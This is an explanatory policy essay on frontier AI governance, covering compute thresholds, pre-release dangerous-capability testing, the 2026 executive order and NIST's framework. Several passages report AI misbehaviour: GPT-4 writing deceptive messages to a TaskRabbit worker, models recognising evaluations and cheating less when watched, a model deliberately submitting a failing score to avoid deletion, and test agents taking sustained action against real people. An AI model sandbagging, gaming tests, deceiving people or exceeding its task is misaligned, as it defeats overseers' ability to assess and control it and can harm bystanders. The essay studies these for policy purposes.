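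All compute thresholds have a loophole when developers publish their models' weights. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. One company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has exceeded the threshold by itself. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for openly releasing models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold. In this example, the wider margin would begin at 10^24 FLOP, and Llama 2 would have fallen just below it.

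Anderljung and colleagues found none of these options fully satisfying and made no definite recommendation. They also considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but they worried that the regulator would extend the list over time, and a developer could not use the list to predict whether its next model would have any of them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed the same choice with senators in May 2023. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but preferred one based on capabilities because it would be more accurate, though harder to define. Microsoft advised officials to start with compute and move to capabilities as ways of measuring them improved. Neither position solves the problem of timing, because a capability test can help decide whether to release a model but comes too late to help decide whether to train it. Heim and Koessler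 considered forecasts of capabilities still too unreliable to guide the decision to train.

### The three numbers in the executive order

Executive Order 14110 set a fixed threshold, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations counted, a developer could not avoid coverage by switching to whole-number arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

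The order's remaining threshold applied to hardware. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* pointed out that companies could have obligations because of their computing clusters as well as their models. The order covered clusters in a single data centre that had connections of over 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Companies above these thresholds had to report to the Commerce Department.

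The training and cluster thresholds fit together. A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to train a model at the general threshold. Chips do not reach their theoretical maximum during training, so a real run would take several weeks. Such a cluster would need around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, if each performs about 10^15 operations per second. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, now has the power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At full speed it could do 10^26 operations in less than two days.

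People often confuse the total number of operations used to train a model with the number a computer can perform per second. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, gave the order's training threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". A machine that fast would be a million times faster than the clusters the order covered.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that the order did not explain why it used 10^26. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions and update them regularly, and the published figures were meant to apply only until the Secretary had set them. According to KSL, people who had drafted such rules acknowledged that the rules were an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing models from the next generation.

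Scott Wiener, a California state senator, gave a fuller reason for the same number. His Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. Wiener wrote that developers had already tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a threshold above those models would exempt many known to be unable to cause critical harm. His argument is close to the white paper's comparison with safe models, and he used it to support a specific number. It justifies a threshold above existing models but doesn't show that danger begins at 10^26 in particular.

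Heim and Koessler say a threshold can cover only models beyond the current frontier, also cover those at the frontier, or add a margin below it. In 2024 the American threshold covered only models beyond the frontier, since no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 also covered frontier models that people were already using. The lower threshold creates more paperwork, but it lets a regulator check companies' statements that their present models are safe.

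| Rule | Threshold in training compute | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million | Vetoed |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule (2025) | 10^26 operations | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
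| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | In force |

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" This objection has little force against the order, because a company planning such a model would have had to report it but could then have gone ahead. It would have more force against a licensing requirement.

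### Whether compute is a good proxy for danger

Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, was one of the white paper's 24 listed authors. A year later she called the thresholds that governments had adopted "shortsighted" and thought they would probably not reduce risk.

Part of her evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Over about two years, the best scores on a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion parameters.

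The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly as much as the largest Llama 2 took, with about a ninth of the parameters. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 therefore outperformed Falcon with a fifth of the compute, rather than the twentieth that the parameter counts would suggest. A fivefold reduction is still enough to move a model from above a threshold to well below it.

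Hooker's more serious objection is that developers can improve a model after training, while the threshold counts only training compute. They can let it read whole books at once, or have it write several answers and choose the best. Some of these methods use a lot of compute each time someone runs the model (inference) but add little or nothing to the training total. Hooker cites research estimating that matching the gain from some of them would take 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The threshold also treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training.

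She also found gaps in how governments defined the measure. Some models consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them on any given input, and the rules did not specify whether to count the compute for all the parts. They also did not cover products that pass work between several models, each below the threshold, even though the combination may be more capable than any of them.

The biological threshold had several of these problems. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that they were decidedly riskier than earlier models. The threshold was also easy to avoid, because it applied only to models trained primarily on biological data. A developer could keep that data below half of the total and face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica, a science model from Meta,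 could work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

Heim and Koessler do not defend this number either. They think that data quality matters much more for specialised biology tools, and that researchers have published little on how such tools improve with compute. They also think a threshold would cover too many developers, because these tools need about 100 times less compute than general models.

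Heim and Koessler support the general threshold while conceding that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk, but each connection is loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. But a crude measure can be good enough to decide which models to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does. Similarly, Heim and Koessler would use compute to pick out models for testing and then use the test results to decide what safeguards to require.

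On this view, the order's threshold was reasonable because it mainly required companies to report. The EU also lets a company show that a model above its threshold does not pose a systemic risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends registration thresholds on similar grounds. If the threshold is too low, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, but the government learns much more about who is building what. The paper accepts that a rule forbidding some kinds of deployment would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits, and criteria that officials could revise.

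Using the threshold as a filter to select models for testing answers the complaint that it covers harmless models, but dangerous models below the threshold would still not be sent for testing. Heim and Koessler replied that, for the foreseeable future, improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model catch up with one that had used orders of magnitude more compute. A regulator could also set the threshold about one order of magnitude lower to be safe.

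Hooker wanted to replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, such as tests for biological risk. This would guarantee some scrutiny of models already in use and give regulators experience. But a developer could not be sure before training where its model would rank, partly because the tests can't be run until the model exists, so the index suits audits of finished models better than rules about training runs.

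### How a fixed line loses its meaning

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models do as much good as a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate there are four doublings in three years, and

2^4 = 16,

so a developer needs only a sixteenth of the original compute for the same result. A model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in October 2026. That is less than a third of what GPT-4 used.

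The chips also get cheaper to use. According to Heim and Koessler, the amount of AI computing that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, or grows about 2.7-fold in three years. They estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million in 2024, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of matching that model about 43-fold over three years, to some $1.6 million. Far more organisations can afford that, including many that regulators don't know about.

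The white paper suggested lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler see a dilemma in this, since a lower threshold keeps up with capability but covers start-ups and academics, whom the government must then supervise, while a higher one keeps the numbers manageable but lets more capable models through. They also doubt that the threshold should fall as fast as algorithms improve, because defences may improve too, and experience may show that models of a certain ability are less dangerous than people feared. They advise officials to review the threshold at least every couple of months.

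Heim and Koessler considered adjusting for efficiency directly through a measure called effective compute, which expresses how much compute a model would have needed if algorithms had not improved since some earlier model. But the result depends on the test used to compare the models, and only the developer has the information to calculate it well. They thought the measure was useful inside companies but not yet for regulators.

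The number of models above a fixed threshold grows over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. By then, a threshold originally meant to single out the next generation of models would cover a large part of the industry.

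### Which models have crossed 10^26

The first model above the general threshold in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and considers the estimate fairly precise. Trump had revoked the order the month before, and no model publicly known to exceed the threshold came out while the order was in force. However, the order also covered training runs that were planned or under way.

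Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI's current summary still gives it as the largest known training run. "Known" matters here, since companies now often keep the figures to themselves. The evidence on two other models from 2025 is much weaker:

| Model | Release | Epoch AI's estimate in FLOP | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
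| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Not given |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have been on either side of the threshold, because Epoch AI's range for it is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an eighth of Grok 4's, is probably too low, because Epoch AI guessed in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

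That article describes the most important change to the proxy since 2023. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use post-training to make "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Ordinary progress in algorithms, if it doubled efficiency every nine months, would have taken about two and a half years to achieve the same reduction.

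OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and very likely used less training compute. It was the first numbered GPT model for which OpenAI had not greatly increased training compute. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. For a while, therefore, a 10^26 threshold was better at identifying the company that had built the largest cluster than the one that had the most capable model. Heim and Koessler had expected any such change to be gradual.

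Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary. It reasoned that developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further gains would again require bigger training runs. It expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. This growth would support the use of training compute as a proxy for capability, most of all under laws that count post-training, like the EU's. A law that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended, would miss much of the growth.

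Reasoning models also use far more compute when people run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, since someone could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by using more compute on each answer. The gains level off with older models, however, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that makes up the difference during use, but it gives no measured case.

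Adding inference to the total would create a new difficulty, because a developer can state the training compute of a planned model, but inference compute depends on how customers later use it. The same model could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests keeping 10^26 for pre-training and adding a second, lower threshold for some systems. None of the laws that *Beyond Training* surveyed in September 2026 had done anything similar, and all still counted only training compute, though a federal executive order of June 2026 had switched to a capability test.

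## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

A compute threshold can select models for closer examination, but finding out what those models can do requires testing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities throughout a model's life and use the results to decide whether to continue training it and whether to release it. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven of them also co-wrote the July white paper, which based its safety standards on the same kind of testing.

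"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption, such as a war between states. It cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Very few existing tests covered risks of that size, and developers mostly measured things such as bias, truthfulness and offensive language.

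### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues divided the tests into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Their list of nine capabilities includes exploiting flaws in software, helping to build weapons, manipulating people, and spreading to other computers while earning the money to keep running. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that neither the developer nor the user gave it.

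Testers could measure capability by asking a model to break into a practice network and counting how often it succeeds. To measure alignment, they could give the same model a routine programming job, leave someone's password where the model will find it, and see whether it uses the password. A model that can break into the network may still not use the password.

Testers can prove that a model has a capability by seeing it succeed once, but they can't prove that it will behave well in every situation, however many tests it passes. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build than capability tests. A chatbot's written statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

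One proposal was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities are enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

This rule relies heavily on capability tests, which are useful only if the testers try hard to make the model succeed. They have to experiment with prompts, fine-tune the model and connect it to the tools that real users would have. They also have to test versions from before the safety training, since a model that has learned to refuse a request may still be able to carry it out.

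### How the results would affect decisions

Before a large training run, the developer would test its earlier models and small experimental ones, and use the scores to forecast the new model's results. It would then test the new model at regular intervals during the run. If the results were bad enough, it would delay or pause training while it studied the problem, changed its methods or settled for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to promise customers or investors a certain model by a certain date, so they would be free to stop. They thought an auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs.

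Developers would release a model on a small scale first and expand access as evidence of safety accumulated. A regulator could set a minimum period for testing before release, including time for outside testers. Tests would continue after release, because users find new applications and developers update their models. A company might also have to test a powerful model before using it internally, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into the company's own software.

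The results would also affect what the company disclosed and how well it guarded the model. It could report alarming findings to other developers or to regulators, and share its risk assessment for criticism before release. If a model had dangerous capabilities, the company would have to protect it from hackers and disloyal staff. It would also have to protect other systems from the model by restricting its network access, monitoring it and preparing to disable it quickly.

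A company's own researchers know its model best and have the fullest access to it, but Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers to test it too. They also wanted independent auditors to judge whether the model was safe to release, and suggested that governments make such audits compulsory for highly capable general-purpose systems.

### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had already set a small precedent by testing GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release in early 2023. Beth Barnes explained in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that ARC was looking for the ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. Barnes did not think existing systems could pose very large risks, but thought this might change quickly.

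A language model only produces text, so ARC's testers connected it to a program that turned the text into actions. The program gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the types of action it could take. The model chose an action, received the result and chose again, while a human overseer watched and could intervene. At first the testers had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking on links and describing pages at its request. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview in Asterisk, Barnes said the team didn't expect this help to affect the conclusions much, because automated browsing was clearly coming. By the time of the interview, plug-ins already provided it.

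The testers also used GPT-4 to write messages, some deceptive, to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and other testers separately examined the model's cybersecurity abilities and whether it could buy certain chemicals.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own. It called the evaluation preliminary and wanted more robust ones. OpenAI had given ARC several early versions of GPT-4 to test, but ARC could not fine-tune them and did not have the final version. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations.

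The result is therefore reasonable evidence about the early versions but weaker evidence about the product OpenAI sold. The testing was more impressive as a precedent, because two competing companies had let an outsider look for dangers in models they had not yet widely released.

### The four levels of risk

ARC reached a judgement from its tests, but no rule connected it to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4. In July, Anderljung and colleagues proposed such a rule, under which a developer would assess each model's risks and assign it to one of four levels. The level would determine how the developer could release the model.

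| Result of the assessment | Release rule |
|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely, even if people later enhance the model | No special restrictions, though other laws still apply |
| The testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain | Release with close monitoring and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties; the restrictions could end after perhaps 12 months without bad news |
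| Some uses are severely dangerous and others are safe | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain uses |
| The developer cannot reliably reduce the severe risks | No release; the developer secures the model against theft and considers deleting it |

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that is unusually good at programming. Its testers ask the model to break into a copy of a water utility's network, and it fails in all 50 attempts. An outside auditor then gives the model better tools, and it gets halfway through the attack. Nobody has found a severe risk, but the company now has reason to expect that someone with still better tools might complete the attack, so the model belongs on the second level. The company offers it through a chatbot, keeps the weights private and watches for new techniques.

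Six months later a researcher publishes one. The company repeats the test, and the model succeeds in 15 of 50 attempts. Since most programming work is still harmless, the company moves the model to the third level. It gives help with network security only to customers whose identity it has verified, and pays experts to attack these safeguards. If the safeguards hold, the model stays on the market. If the experts keep getting past them and the company has no remedy, the model is on the fourth level and the company should withdraw it. If nothing like this had happened during the year, the model could have moved to the first level.

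The company could tighten the rules only because it had kept the weights. If it had published them, it could have done nothing about the new technique. The levels therefore favour restricted release whenever there is doubt, and restricted release creates the unequal access that Jeremy Howard objected to.

### What experts thought of testing

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023 for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and 51 replied. The survey asked how far respondents agreed that companies trying to build AGI should adopt each of 50 practices.

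Of the 51 people surveyed, 50 (98%) somewhat or strongly agreed with assessing risks before release. The same share agreed with dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming and outside audits of models. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice in the survey. Respondents from the companies were more favourable than those from universities or civil society, so at least these employees did not oppose testing.

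The survey is good evidence of a consensus among specialists in AI safety and governance. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, because Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in safety and governance, and those who declined to take part may have had different opinions. Respondents also agreed more on principles than on some details. Notifying a government body before release was among the five practices with the lowest average support, though most respondents still favoured it. And 13.7% disagreed with treating updates to a model similarly to new models, a practice that would address one of the main weaknesses of testing.

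### What the tests could miss

A model that fails a test may still have the capability. Testers may have used the wrong prompt or tools, as with GPT-3 before anyone tried step-by-step prompts. Chance matters too. If a model succeeds at a task in 5.8% of attempts, the probability that it fails 50 times in a row is

(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05,

or one in twenty. A run of 50 failures therefore can't rule out a success rate of that size. If 1,000 people then tried the same task with the released model, about 58 of them would succeed.

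Tests also go out of date. ARC sensibly tried to anticipate one improvement by having a person browse the web for the model, but testers can't anticipate every improvement. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a model may later use other models, not yet built, as tools. They recommended testing again after significant updates, which helps when the developer makes the update but much less when other people modify published weights.

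In 2023 the companies chose their own testers. OpenAI and Anthropic decided whether ARC could examine their models, and OpenAI decided which versions ARC would see. There is no sign that ARC softened its findings, but a tester that needs a company's permission to test again has a reason to avoid offending it. The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July promised some testing by independent experts, but the companies were still responsible for finding those experts.

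The most serious gap was that nobody had set a pass mark. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that tests cover a wide range of difficulty, so that developers could see a model approaching a danger threshold, but they did not specify any threshold. The white paper also gave no success rate at which a model should change levels. In the example of the water utility, the company could have decided that 15 successes in 50 attempts was tolerable without violating any published standard. Executive Order 14110 later required some developers to report their test results but did not specify a result that would prevent release.

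A pass mark would have tempted developers to train models to the test. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company built cars to pass emissions tests. A developer who trains a model on the test questions, deliberately or because the questions are online, raises its score without making it safer. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that testers keep some tests private.

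### Models that recognise a test

Situational awareness was one of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. It includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used for real, which could let it behave well only during tests. They discussed this mainly as a future problem, but testers now measure it routinely.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI's tests showed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who only look for such remarks will miss most cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*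 reports Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested.

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Still, when a model correctly identifies evaluations 80% of the time, testers can hardly assume it believes their scenario is real. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) a weakening in several of the properties that let monitors, often other AI models, catch an AI agent before it causes harm. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

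Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a sentence saying the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

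In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but it did substantially better when told the test's correct purpose and substantially worse when told an incorrect one.

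The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's sentence also hinted at the purpose by mentioning behaviour. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the model infers the testers want. This is a problem for any rule that uses a test score to decide on release.

Both experiments concerned what models tend to do. Capability tests have a different weakness because they depend on the model trying its best. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. A regulator who trusted that score would have assigned the model too low a level. Fine-tuning a model to do its best is one possible check, but it requires the kind of access that ARC did not have in 2023.

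The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommended gradual release, live monitoring, preparation for incidents and repeated authorisation. Apart from the repeated authorisation, this is close to what Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, which included continued testing after release.

### When the test is the hazard

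Shevlane and colleagues had also warned that a badly run test of whether a model can spread to other computers might let it do so. Several tests did cause harm in 2026, although of a different kind.

AISI gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, to match what a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing after tightening internet controls, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering their design.

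Anthropic disclosed four incidents in hacking tests that one outside partner had built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is normal in such tests. The usual worry about test awareness is that a model may behave better when it believes it is being tested, but it may also attack a real computer because it has good reason to think the computer is simulated.

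### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's administration had revoked Biden's order and shown little interest in testing models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), said this was the first time the administration had directly engaged with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

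According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allowed 30. The administration had also reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald.

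Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and related work, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers, which works in three steps:

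1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the general public may wait longer. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need access to such models. Early access is meant to let defenders use a model to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals can use it to attack them. This makes good sense for hacking, where a repair removes the danger. It would work less well for biological weapons, because a month's notice would not be enough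 for a hospital to get a vaccine.

The order also does not allow section 3 to be read as authorizing compulsory licences or approval before release. A company can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release its model regardless of what the NSA finds. The law firm Skadden nevertheless suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

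Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the order sets no deadline for the government's answer. It added that developers may learn little about how officials tested their models, and that without a published standard they have little basis for disputing a designation.

The 2023 and 2026 plans both depend on testing models before release, but they have different purposes:

| | Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
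|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Any extreme risk from misuse or misalignment | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Tests of what a model tends to do | Yes | None specified |
| Testers | Developers, outside researchers and auditors | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding |
| Timing | Before, during and after training, and after release | Before release to trusted partners |
| If the model is dangerous | More safeguards, delay or no release | Early access for the government and selected defenders |
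| Disclosure | Reports to regulators, other developers or the public | Classified benchmarks |

The order fills two gaps in the 2023 proposals by allowing a government body, rather than the company, to do the testing and by requiring that body to set a threshold. But a developer may still release a model that crosses the threshold.

### How the framework has worked since August

The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It did invite AI companies to review the document, as SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported. The timing was delicate because rogue AI agents had breached companies only weeks earlier, as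 Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Without a list of participants, it is hard to judge whether a voluntary system is enough. A mandate would add little if every leading developer submits its models, but if an important one stays out, the NSA may not be able to test that company's model until its release.

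The secrecy soon led the nonprofit Protect Democracy to sue federal agencies for information about the framework, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A coalition of groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large companies had an advantage because they had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out.

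In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. It also called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order has none. Having the research centres assess models would take extra time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days.

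The administration agreed in September to some kind of settlement with Protect Democracy over the documents, but then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is a respectable argument for some of this secrecy. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that test materials could help people build more dangerous models, and that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. These are much stronger reasons to hide the questions than to hide how a company applies, how long it waits for an answer, or how it can contest one.

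## Building on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

A company that tests its models also has to decide who runs the tests, who sees the results and who can stop a release. In 2023 the main federal guidance on organising this work was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued that January. NIST, a measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and tests products but does not regulate companies.

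Congress ordered NIST to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts before publishing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a bank, a hospital or OpenAI.

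The framework's core is a list of 72 outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, lines of responsibility and culture. "Map" covers working out who will use a system, for what, and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results. Organisations may choose the outcomes that suit them, and NIST does not treat the list as a checklist.

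### A biological risk taken through the four functions

Before releasing a general-purpose model with extensive knowledge of biology, a developer's staff might worry that the model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

Under "govern", the company would write a policy on such risks, train its staff and make senior executives responsible for the decisions. It would also set up ways to run tests, identify incidents and share information. The framework does not specify whether the safety team can overrule the executive who wants to release the model.

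Under "map", the company would record the model's intended uses and estimate how likely and how serious each possible harm is. NIST suggests basing these estimates on expected use, past uses of similar systems, incident reports and outside feedback. These sources work well for hiring tools, which employers have used for years, but they offered little help with biological weapons in 2023, when there was no record of attacks to learn from. The company would also have to set its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is willing to accept to achieve its objectives.

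Under "Measure," a company chooses tests, starting with the most significant risks, and brings in independent assessors or at least experts who did not build the system. The company might ask 40 volunteers with no training in biology to plan a laboratory procedure for a harmless microbe, half using the model and half using only a search engine. If experts judged that six of the 20 plans made with the model would work, compared with two of the other 20, the difference could easily be due to chance because the groups are so small. The framework does not give a minimum number of volunteers, a list of tasks or a score that should cause alarm. If the company cannot measure the risk, it is supposed to document that and consider other ways to track it.

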